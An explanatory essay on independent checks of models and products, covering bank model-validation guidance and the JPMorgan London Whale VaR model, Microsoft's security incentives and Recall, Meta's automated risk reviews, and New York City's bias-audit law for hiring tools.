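OpenAI chose its outside assessors and set the terms of their work. US banks have had less say over who checks their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on validating models in May 2000. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued a broader version, usually called by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Both regulators expected validation to be largely independent, and probably no other industry has faced that expectation for so long.

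On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance, with a shorter and looser text, but the 2011 version is still the clearest description of how independent validation should work.

### What regulators expected from 2011

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This covered both formulas for pricing bonds and machine-learning systems that score loan applicants. It also covered methods based on expert judgement, provided the output was a number. A chatbot that answers mortgage questions in words would arguably have fallen outside the definition.

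The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a third bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) states that a bank should keep one inventory of every model it is using, is developing or has recently retired. Each entry should give the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, who developed and validated it, and when the next validation is due. Each entry should also state how long the bank expects the model to remain valid, so that approval is not permanent.

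The central idea in SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives if they work separately from the developers and the bank judges them on the quality of their reviews. They also need the technical skill to find faults and the authority to get them fixed. The regulators suggested judging influence by whether the bank has changed models, or how it uses them, because of what validators found.

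They also warned banks not to rely on complaints from the people who use a model. A trader will object to a model that makes a position look too risky, but is less likely to object to one that makes it look too safe.

### One credit model from start to finish

Imagine a bank that wants a machine-learning model to estimate how likely an applicant is to default on a personal loan within a year. Under SR 11-7, the model would go through roughly these steps:

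| Step | Who can stop or restrict the model | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The lending department, which owns the model | Purpose, data, assumptions and test results |
| Validation before first use | Risk-control staff, acting on the validators' findings | Validation report listing faults and limits |
| Approval | Risk-control staff, who may also grant a temporary exception | Inventory entry with restrictions and the next validation date |
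| Everyday use | Risk-control staff | Code changes, monitoring results, and cases where staff overruled the model |
| Review at least once a year | Risk-control staff | Comparison of predicted and actual defaults |
| Internal audit | The board, which receives the auditors' findings | Audit report on whether the other steps took place |

The validator starts with the developers' documents, which should be clear enough for someone who has never seen the model. She changes an applicant's income slightly to check that the score does not jump, tries extreme values, and compares the results with scores from a credit bureau. If she finds that the developers used data only from customers who applied in branches, although the bank also wants to use the model online, she can recommend limiting its use to branch customers until the developers have better data. She can take the problem to more senior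 managers if the lending department objects. The bank should reject the model if the fault is too serious to fix within the model's design.

Once the model is in use, the bank can compare its predictions with real outcomes. A prediction that 3% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year means the bank expects 300 defaults. If the prediction is right and borrowers default independently of each other, the actual number will usually be between about 267 and 333. If 380 default, someone should investigate, though a recession could be the cause. Because the full count takes a year, the bank also needs an earlier warning, such as the share of borrowers who miss their first payment.

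The bank should also study the cases where loan officers overruled the model. If their decisions regularly turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs revising.

An outsider could learn a good deal about the model from these records, but less about a single refusal. An investigator reconstructing a refusal would also need the applicant's data and score from that day, which an inventory does not contain. The regulators anticipated that developers would neglect documentation, since people who already know a model see little value in describing it, and told banks to give staff incentives to write it.

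### The model that halved JPMorgan's risk

JPMorgan Chase approved a badly flawed model less than ten months after SR 11-7 appeared. Its Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion in surplus deposits. In 2012 it lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The trader, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his trades were large enough to move the market. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the model's approval from emails, interviews and the bank's own task-force report.

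The model calculated value at risk (VaR), here an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on about five trading days in 100. The VaR limit was $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the whole bank. In mid-January 2012 the traders' purchases pushed both the office and the bank over their limits for four days.

The traders could have reduced their positions. But the investment office had nearly finished a new VaR model that would produce a lower risk estimate, and the office's chief risk officer called the model the most important remedy. On 23 January the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary bank-wide limit of $140 million. The staff who requested it said they expected the new model to end the breach.

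Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst who worked with the traders, had built most of the new model, although he had never designed a VaR model before. He told the Subcommittee that Javier Martin-Artajo, who ran the trading operation, had put him under a lot of pressure to finish quickly. Martin-Artajo had a reason to want lower figures, because in December he had proposed cutting the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. More than half of the cut would come from changing models.

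The bank also had a legitimate reason to want a new model. According to Hagan, its losses had not exceeded its VaR on any day in the previous year, whereas with a well-calibrated model it would have expected about 12 such days. This was good evidence that the old model was too cautious in calm markets, but it did not show how much lower the VaR should be or how the model would perform in a crisis.

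JPMorgan had a Model Review Group in its risk division, separate from the traders. The group found mathematical and operational problems in a new model, including error-prone calculations on spreadsheets. It asked the developers for plans to fix the problems, with dates, but they set no dates and never completed the plans. The group did little back-testing, which compares a model's past forecasts with what happened, because the investment office lacked the data. It also did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, although the bank normally ran two versions side by side for several months.

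The bank approved the model on 30 January anyway. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the Subcommittee found no evidence that the reviewers had asked why.

### Why the reviewers did not stop it

A week earlier, Martin-Artajo had told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank's task force, quoted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found some evidence that the reviewers sped up in response and may have become more willing to overlook the operational flaws. In SR 11-7's terms, the reviewers had the competence to find serious faults but lacked, or did not use, the influence to get them fixed.

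Approving the model before it was repaired lost most of that influence. The traders had needed the repairs to get approval for their lower figure. Once they had the figure, repairs could only take up their time or raise it again. Setting a date for the approval to expire would have kept some of the pressure on them. SR 11-7 listed deadlines as one way to control temporary exceptions.

The bank also kept the office's old limit of $95 million with the new model, although someone had recommended cutting it to $70 million. The cut might not have constrained the office much, because on 6 April the new model put its VaR at $68 million, just under the lower limit. The old model would have put it at $192 million.

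Blocking the VaR model might not have prevented the losses. Dimon testified that the model had allowed the traders to take more risk and had contributed to what happened. But another risk measure was more than 1,000% over its limit by mid-April, and managers let the breach continue. They had already raised the VaR limit once and could have raised it again. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) also criticised the Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems, which a better model would not have fixed.

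JPMorgan restored the old model in May 2012. By April 2013 it had used at least four VaR models for the portfolio in 15 months, according to *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), a news report reposted by Better Markets.

Supervision did not prevent the approval. JPMorgan sent its supervisor, the OCC, copies of internal emails about the proposed change, and the OCC asked no questions. The bank did not need the OCC's permission for a VaR model it used only for internal risk management. In November 2012, after the losses, the OCC judged the bank's management of its VaR models "an unsafe and unsound banking practice".

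The supervisor's powers mattered more for finding out what had happened. In March 2012 Hagan emailed colleagues about sorting trades into whichever category would require the least capital. One of them phoned and advised him to "not put these things in email". Investigators could quote that advice because the call was recorded. The British regulator required firms to record calls about trading. A company that controls all its own records could have left the call unrecorded.

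### What changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, keeps the idea of effective challenge but gives banks more freedom:

| Subject | 2011 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates using statistical or similar theories | Only complex methods of this kind, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
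| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mostly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, with controls such as deadlines | Possible for an urgent business need, with controls such as limits on use |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Validators' pay | Should reflect the quality of their reviews | No advice |
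| Documentation | Clear to someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |

The regulators also state that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice, the standard the OCC applied to JPMorgan in 2012. A bank therefore has less reason to fear an examiner who finds weak validation before it has caused trouble.

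The allowance for urgent business needs is sensible when a bank has to replace a failing fraud detector overnight. But JPMorgan's traders could also have called their need urgent, since they were over their limit. Under the new text, a bank in this position should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and decide on controls. Unlike the 2011 text, the new text does not mention a deadline for finishing the validation.

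The guidance still covers machine learning that is neither generative nor agentic, such as the loan-scoring model above. It excludes AI agents and generative models, such as those behind chatbots. The regulators call these "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls. A bank with both a loan-scoring model and a mortgage chatbot would therefore have detailed advice about validating only the loan-scoring model. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

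The OCC partly filled this gap in the autumn with a framework for its examiners. The framework lists 16 areas that examiners may consider when a bank uses generative or agentic AI, including testing, documentation and auditability, and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). The OCC advises examiners to judge a system by the harm it could do, so a simple program that can make payments may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework does not set requirements for banks.

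Examiners have been paying more attention to AI even as the written guidance has loosened. By June they had begun asking about it in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that an umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions and risk levels for examiners to use. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks.

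Opinions differ on whether examiners need new rules. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure these systems operate safely. State attorneys general want Congress to tighten control of agentic AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

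### Delay, backlogs and better models

Validation takes scarce staff time, and a broad definition of a model increases the number of reviews. Suppose a hypothetical bank has 400 models, each needing a yearly review that takes one validator two weeks. If each validator works 44 weeks a year, 15 of them can finish 330 reviews. The backlog grows by 70 reviews a year, even without new models. The bank can hire more validators, make new models wait, or shorten the reviews until they become a formality. If a narrower definition excluded 100 of the simplest models, the same staff could review the other 300 and still have some time for new ones.

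This appears to be part of the reason for the 2026 changes. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the new definition is meant to cover fewer systems and to help banks that were unsure which of their tools counted. The OCC had already told small banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, which suggests that some had believed it did.

The regulators say they drew on supervisory experience and industry feedback. But neither the 2011 guidance nor its replacement gives figures for how long validation delays models, how often validators reject them, or how much it improves them. It is therefore hard to tell from these texts whether the regulators have removed wasted effort or useful checks.

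Counting rejected models would not show whether validation works. Validators may reject nothing because they are weak, or because developers are careful when they know their models will be checked. Comparing strictly validated models with lightly validated ones would also mislead, because banks check their riskiest models most strictly.

A bank could get better evidence by keeping the version that the developers first submitted and running it in shadow mode, without using it for loan decisions. Suppose that version predicts 300 defaults, the version revised after validation predicts 360, and 370 borrowers default. The validators' changes would have made the forecast more accurate, and the bank could compare that gain with the weeks of delay. Over many models, it would learn which kinds of review improved forecasts enough to justify the delay. This method would miss the faults that developers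 fixed in advance because they expected a validator to find them.

### What a technology company could copy

A technology company could adopt much of this without a regulator. It could keep an inventory of its models with the name of the person who approved each one, let approvals expire, and require an explanation whenever a new version makes a risk look much smaller. It could also let its testers restrict a product as well as block it, so that they could act more easily on a moderate concern. The testers who thought ChatGPT's April 2025 update felt slightly off might then have limited it to a small group of users until someone had built a test for flattery.

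Frequent releases would be harder to reconcile with the banks' methods. JPMorgan usually runs two models side by side for several months, which would not fit a product that changes every ten weeks. Outcomes are also harder to observe, because a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but a chatbot company may never learn whether its chatbot's advice harmed someone. Its validators would have to look for harm by following up with users or reading samples of conversations.

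A bank also has a stronger reason of its own to validate models, because it often loses money when they are wrong. JPMorgan bore the $6.2 billion loss itself. The 2026 text defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and the 2011 text listed financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. Even in banking, this kind of validation does not directly protect a good borrower whom a model wrongly rejects, since losing one customer costs the bank little. If a technology company copied the method unchanged, its validators would look mainly for harm to the company. The company would have to tell them to count harm to users and other people too.

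The largest difference is that most technology companies have no supervisor who can routinely examine their records. At a bank, a validator whose manager wants to ignore a finding can point out that an examiner may later read the report. The examiner may still not catch a bad approval, as the OCC's silence in January 2012 shows. In a company without examiners, the validator needs the support of senior managers, who may be the people pressing for the launch.

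Technology companies that sell models to banks face some of this pressure indirectly. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was supposed to obtain the supplier's test results and evidence of how the model was developed, then validate its own use of the model. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, notes that banks' service providers had also relied heavily on the earlier guidance. The 2026 text still calls for banks to validate the models they buy, but allows for suppliers withholding their code, data or methods. Unlike a person using a free chatbot, a large bank has the bargaining power to give suppliers a commercial reason to keep the evidence, because it can refuse to buy a model it cannot test.

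## How Microsoft and Meta changed product teams' accountability

Microsoft and Meta changed their product teams' accountability in opposite directions. In 2024, Microsoft began basing part of its executives' pay, and part of every employee's performance review, on security. In 2025, Meta began letting product teams launch most changes without a human reviewer's approval.

Microsoft's change covers the security of all its products, and Meta's covers privacy, child safety and other risks to users. Both apply to AI features, among others, and both affect how much a product team will slow down to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people.

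### The breach behind Microsoft's new rules

In summer 2023, hackers working for the Chinese state broke into Microsoft Exchange Online mailboxes at 22 organisations, according to Claims Journal (2024). They targeted hundreds of people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyberattacks, reported in April 2024 that Microsoft had "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes the board's conclusion that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

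The US State Department had noticed the intrusion using detailed mailbox logs, which Microsoft included only in its more expensive licences at the time. Customers on cheaper plans lacked the logs to make the same check. After the attack, Microsoft gave more of these customers access to the logs at no extra charge.

In a memo of 3 May 2024, *Prioritizing security above all else*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to "Do security" when it conflicted with another priority, even if that meant putting off new features. He also promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress towards the company's security plans. The memo did not name anyone who could stop a release.

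### What security is worth to an executive

In the year to June 2024, Nadella's bonus formula had no separate category for security. Russian hackers read the emails of some of Microsoft's senior leaders that year, and the review board published its report, but the formula still produced a cash bonus of $10.66 million, 42% above target. Nadella proposed a cut, and the directors paid him $5.2 million, according to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*. His total pay still rose by more than $30 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

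The directors added a security category for the following year. The figures in Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) imply this breakdown of Nadella's target pay:

| Part of target pay | Amount | Share of total | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | 4.2% | Fixed |
| Bonus, financial | $5.25 million | 8.8% | Revenue and operating income |
| Bonus, security | $0.75 million | 1.3% | The directors' judgement |
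| Bonus, products and culture | $1.5 million | 2.5% | The directors' judgement |
| Stock | $50 million | 83.3% | Revenue growth, adjusted for shareholder return |

Microsoft's directors gave Nadella a security score of 140% out of a possible 200%, which was worth $1.05 million. A score of zero would have cost him less than a fifth of the amount he voluntarily gave up in 2024. By comparison, his target stock award grows by $12.5 million if the company's three-year shareholder return ranks at the 70th percentile of large US companies instead of the 60th.

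Security counts for slightly more in the pay of other senior leaders. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a House committee in June 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual part of their bonuses. That is about a sixth of the whole bonus. For Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, that share comes to roughly $417,000 at target, or 1.8% of her target pay.

I doubt sums like these would change an executive's mind about a profitable launch.

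A published score may matter more because a low one would be embarrassing. The directors can also still cut a bonus outright, as they did in 2024.

When a task is hard to measure, the better remedy in the multitask model is to weaken the rewards for competing tasks. Microsoft changed those rewards without weakening them. Between 2023 and 2025, it dropped several usage measures from its executives' stock award, including active Windows devices, Teams use and LinkedIn visits, and based the award on revenue growth instead. Executives therefore still gain from any launch that raises sales.

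### How the directors judge security

Anyone can check the financial part of the bonus, because Microsoft published both its revenue target for the year to June 2025, $290.64 billion, and the result, $289.18 billion. For security, it published a list of achievements. It said Nadella had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the Secure Future Initiative, the company's security programme, and had made "quantifiable progress" on all six of its parts. It also said Microsoft had helped more than 700 rural hospitals with cybersecurity.

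Much of this is effort rather than results, and the hospital work has little to do with whether Microsoft's own products are secure. The filing gives no criteria for a score of 100% or 60%. It mentions no missed milestone, although security was the lowest of Nadella's three operational scores. His operational scores averaged 151.67% in 2025, the same as in 2024, when security was not a category.

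Microsoft reported in April 2025 that five of its security programme's 28 objectives were nearly complete and 11 had advanced significantly. But Microsoft chose the objectives and assessed its own progress, and completing them is useful only if it makes break-ins harder. In July 2025, weeks after the bonus year ended, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier patch had not fully fixed. The attack shows why a count of completed objectives is a poor substitute for a record of breaches, their causes and how long each flaw stayed open. It doesn't show that the programme failed, since nobody knows how many other attacks the programme prevented.

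Shareholders can object to the directors' judgement only through an advisory vote on the executives' pay as a whole. In 2025 about 92% approved, according to Microsoft's voting results (2025). The company can reclaim pay after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts, but those grounds would not clearly cover an ordinary security failure discovered after it had paid the bonus.

Nadella's pay for the year to June 2026 fell by about 6%, to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* that his cash bonus was lower because Xbox content revenue fell by 5%.

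### Security in every employee's review

Microsoft's change to performance reviews applies to the people who write and test its software. In August 2024 Kathleen Hogan, then the company's chief people officer, told staff in a memo that security was now a "Core Priority" for everyone. Neowin's *Microsoft makes security a Core Priority and part of employee performance reviews* reports that security would count towards bonuses and pay rises.

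Microsoft employees record their security work in Connect, the company's internal review tool. Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security* quotes Hogan insisting that this was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise". That depends on the managers who read the entries. An engineer who finds a serious flaw a week before launch needs a manager who will credit her for the delay. But that manager probably has a launch date to meet too, so it is easier for both of them if she writes about a training course instead of the flaw.

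Microsoft could reduce this problem by asking for entries that others can verify, such as a flaw fixed or a test added, and having someone outside the team check a sample. If that reviewer could also get the product changed, the review would come closer to the "effective challenge" that bank regulators want. Microsoft placed deputy security chiefs alongside the executives who run engineering and made them jointly responsible for managing risk. A worried engineer can take concerns to a deputy, but joint responsibility gives the deputy less power than a veto would.

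### Recall

On 20 May 2024, 17 days after Nadella's memo, Microsoft announced an AI feature called Recall for a new line of Windows PCs that would go on sale on 18 June. Recall saves an image of the screen every few seconds and lets users search the contents for something they saw earlier. Microsoft stressed that the images stayed on the PC.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, tried Recall before its release and found that it kept the text from the user's screen in an unencrypted database. Windows encrypted the disk, which protects a stolen laptop, but unlocked it when the user logged in. Malware on the PC could then copy everything the user had read or typed since switching Recall on. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a free program that extracted the data. Microsoft had also planned to turn Recall on by default.

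A tester could have found this failure by opening the folder and looking at the file, unlike the rare failures that take 30,000 test cases to find. Either nobody at Microsoft with enough authority had looked, or somebody had and the company went ahead anyway. Microsoft has not published the records that would show which.

On 7 June Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless users turned it on, encrypt the database, and require a face, fingerprint or PIN check to open it. On 13 June it postponed the release and said volunteers in its Windows test programme would get Recall first. In September it described a redesign that processes the screenshots in an isolated part of memory and tries to filter out passwords and card numbers. Microsoft's own attack specialists and an outside security firm had tested the redesign. Volunteers received Recall in November, and the general release began on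 25 April 2025, ten months late.

The redesign of Recall fixed the most serious flaw, but some problems remained. In December 2024 the technology site Tom's Hardware found that the preview had saved a credit card number typed into Notepad. In May 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows messaging app by default because Recall, though optional for the PC's owner, could store messages from other people who had never agreed to it.

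The new incentives cannot explain the original delay, because Microsoft postponed Recall before they took effect. The security category began on 1 July 2024, and the change to reviews came in August. The researchers' findings and political pressure are much better explanations. On the day Microsoft postponed Recall, Smith was answering a House committee's questions about the review board's report. Nadella's memo came before Microsoft announced Recall but did not prevent the announcement. At most, the memo may have made it easier to postpone the product, since anyone arguing for a delay could quote the chief executive.

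Microsoft did most of the Recall redesign under the new rules, which may have helped its security staff get more time. But the company would probably have redesigned it anyway after so much bad publicity. Later AI features would be a better test of the incentives. If outsiders stopped finding flaws in them as basic as an unencrypted database, that would be some evidence that Microsoft's teams were looking for such flaws earlier, though the 34,000 engineers might be more responsible for that than the bonuses.

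### The reviews that Meta owed the FTC

Microsoft changed what it rewarded but did not clearly give anyone new power to stop a launch. Meta left its rewards unchanged and took away its reviewers' power to stop a launch in most cases.

Some of those reviews were legally required. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has supervised Meta's handling of personal data since a 2012 agreement (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, NPR). In July 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much stricter order to settle charges that it had broken that agreement.

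Under the 2019 FTC order, Meta must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and designated compliance officers must certify that the privacy programme complies, and they could face personal penalties if the certification is false. An outside assessor, whom the FTC must approve, must do its own sampling and testing and may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say. The assessor therefore has far better access to Meta's privacy programme than any outsider has to Microsoft's security scores.

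The assessor judges the programme and does not approve individual launches. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps in the programme. The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing anything new until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied. Meta went to court to oppose the proposal.

The FTC order covers privacy, but Meta's internal reviews also looked at harm to minors and at "integrity", the company's word for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. The order gave outsiders no comparable right to check Meta's decisions in those areas.

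### Who decides under the 2025 plan

Internal documents obtained by NPR describe a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments. The rollout sped up in April and May 2025.

| | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a typical change | Human risk assessors | An AI system, usually at once |
| What the decision rests on | The assessors' own examination | The product team's answers to a questionnaire |
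| Who confirms that the team has met the requirements | Assessors, before they approve the launch | The product team |
| When a human reviews the project | By default | When the risk is new or the team asks |

A product team at Meta can describe its own product, receive a list of requirements, and confirm that it has met them. The company judges these teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that privacy is not "what they are primarily evaluated on". He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

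The questionnaire is the weakest point, because even a very good AI system can only assess what the team tells it. Suppose that answering yes to "Could teenagers use this feature?" adds three weeks of work. A team with a deadline can avoid that work without lying, by deciding that the feature is aimed at adults and answering no. A human assessor who knew the product might have asked a follow-up question.

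### Meta's case for automation

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human experts for "novel and complex issues". It also audits the automated decisions. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*, the company said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme and was refining the process as the programme matured.

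The argument for automating reviews is a good one. A company that constantly updates its apps makes many trivial changes, and reviewers who spend time on button colours have less time for a chatbot aimed at teenagers. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated effort if people checked the systems. An automated process may also be more consistent than tired reviewers.

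But the documents show that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and integrity, which are hard to describe as low-risk. Both accounts could be true if Meta automates reviews of only the minor changes in each area. Whether a review is automated would then depend on who decides that the change is minor, and under the plan that is often the product team.

A former executive told NPR that launching more products with less scrutiny "means you're creating higher risks". Another former employee thought the plan was self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly found problems that the company should have taken more seriously. The privacy group EPIC argued that these assessments need human expertise from several disciplines, and pointed to reports that Meta's chatbots had held sexual conversations with minors. Those reports are weak evidence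 against automation, because they came out as the roll-out was beginning. If anything, they suggest that the older process had failed too.

In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation and had told staff that automation had reduced the need for those jobs. The cuts can fairly be attributed to automation, since Meta itself gave that reason. They also make the change harder to reverse, because Meta would have to rebuild the team before it could review most launches by hand again.

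### What an audit of the automated decisions could find

The new process may leave tidier records than the old one. Every project has a completed questionnaire, a decision, a list of requirements and the team's confirmation that it met them. An auditor could search thousands of these records for features that teams described as unsuitable for teenagers, for example, then check how old the users were. But the records contain the team's view of its own product and no longer include objections from a sceptical colleague.

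An audit after launch is also a much weaker check than a required review before launch. Suppose Meta automates the risk review of 9,000 product changes a year, and the system misses a serious risk in 90 of them. An auditor who examines a random 5%, or 450 changes, will find four or five of the 90. That is enough to estimate how often the system fails, but about 85 risky changes will stay in use unless someone else notices them.

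Human reviewers also miss things, so the automated system's error rate should be compared with theirs. The 2019 order required Meta to document its privacy decisions, so the company should have years of human judgements on file. It could run the system on those old projects and have independent experts examine the cases where the system and the reviewers disagreed, particularly those where a later complaint showed which was right. Meta told NPR about its audits, but NPR's report gives no error rate for either the system or the people it replaced.

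The plan also created something close to a natural experiment. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland will keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union. For features that Meta launched in both the EU and the United States, researchers with access to the company's records could compare the problems that emerged in each place before and after spring 2025. If problems increased only in the United States, automation would be a plausible cause. However, stricter European law would complicate the comparison, and so would any fault that the Irish office catches and Meta then fixes everywhere. American users would then benefit from human review that their own launches no longer get by default, and the comparison would understate how much that review helps.

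## Laws that require audits, logs and incident reports

Some newer laws apply in advance to every company that builds or uses a certain kind of AI. By contrast, Microsoft chose its own security incentives, and the FTC imposed stricter rules on Meta only after charging it with breaking an earlier agreement. Of the newer laws, New York City's Local Law 144 has been enforced the longest, since July 2023. It requires employers that use software to screen job applicants to have it audited for bias every year and publish the results. The European Union and California have since passed broader laws, but there is little evidence yet of what they have changed.

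### What a bias audit calculates

For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) then defines an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

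Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.8 |

The auditor repeats this for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8.

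Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can use a tool only if it has been audited within the past year, but can keep using it whatever the audit finds, as long as the employer obeys other discrimination laws. The audit is therefore a tracked evaluation rather than a blocking one. It is also much narrower than a robustness test, because the auditor doesn't have to check whether rewording a résumé changes its score.

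The ratio can be misleading even as a measure of bias, because many applicants don't state their sex or race and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose 20 more women applied in the example without giving their sex. The true ratio would be 0.67 if the tool rejected all 20 and 1.0 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar bounds for real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

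For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers may not interview everyone above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.43.

Ratios for small groups are also a problem, because a single selection can change them substantially. In one of the city's worked examples, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is reasonable statistically. But these women fall below that limit and have the only ratio under 0.8 in the example, so the auditor could leave out the only result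 that suggests a problem. The published summary would still have to give their number and selection rate.

### Employers choose the auditor and judge whether the law applies

The employer must make sure the tool is audited, although the tool's vendor can arrange the audit. The auditor cannot have helped to build or distribute the tool, and cannot work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the city does not assign or approve auditors, according to its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A company can therefore look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor with a reputation for harsh reports may lose business.

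The employer also decides whether the law covers its tool. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can conclude that it needs no audit. Another employer that uses the same software but gives the score slightly more weight would need one, and applicants have no way to see how either employer weighs the score.

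*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct mistakes.

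| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The paper coins the term "null compliance" because the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it prefers to hide. Some employers may also have sent their notices by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for the jobs. Only some of these explanations involve breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which one applies.

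Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. So the law changed at least one company's practice, though nobody knows whether the company treated applicants more fairly as a result.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, break that rule. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so the law seems to have led to some tests that left no public record.

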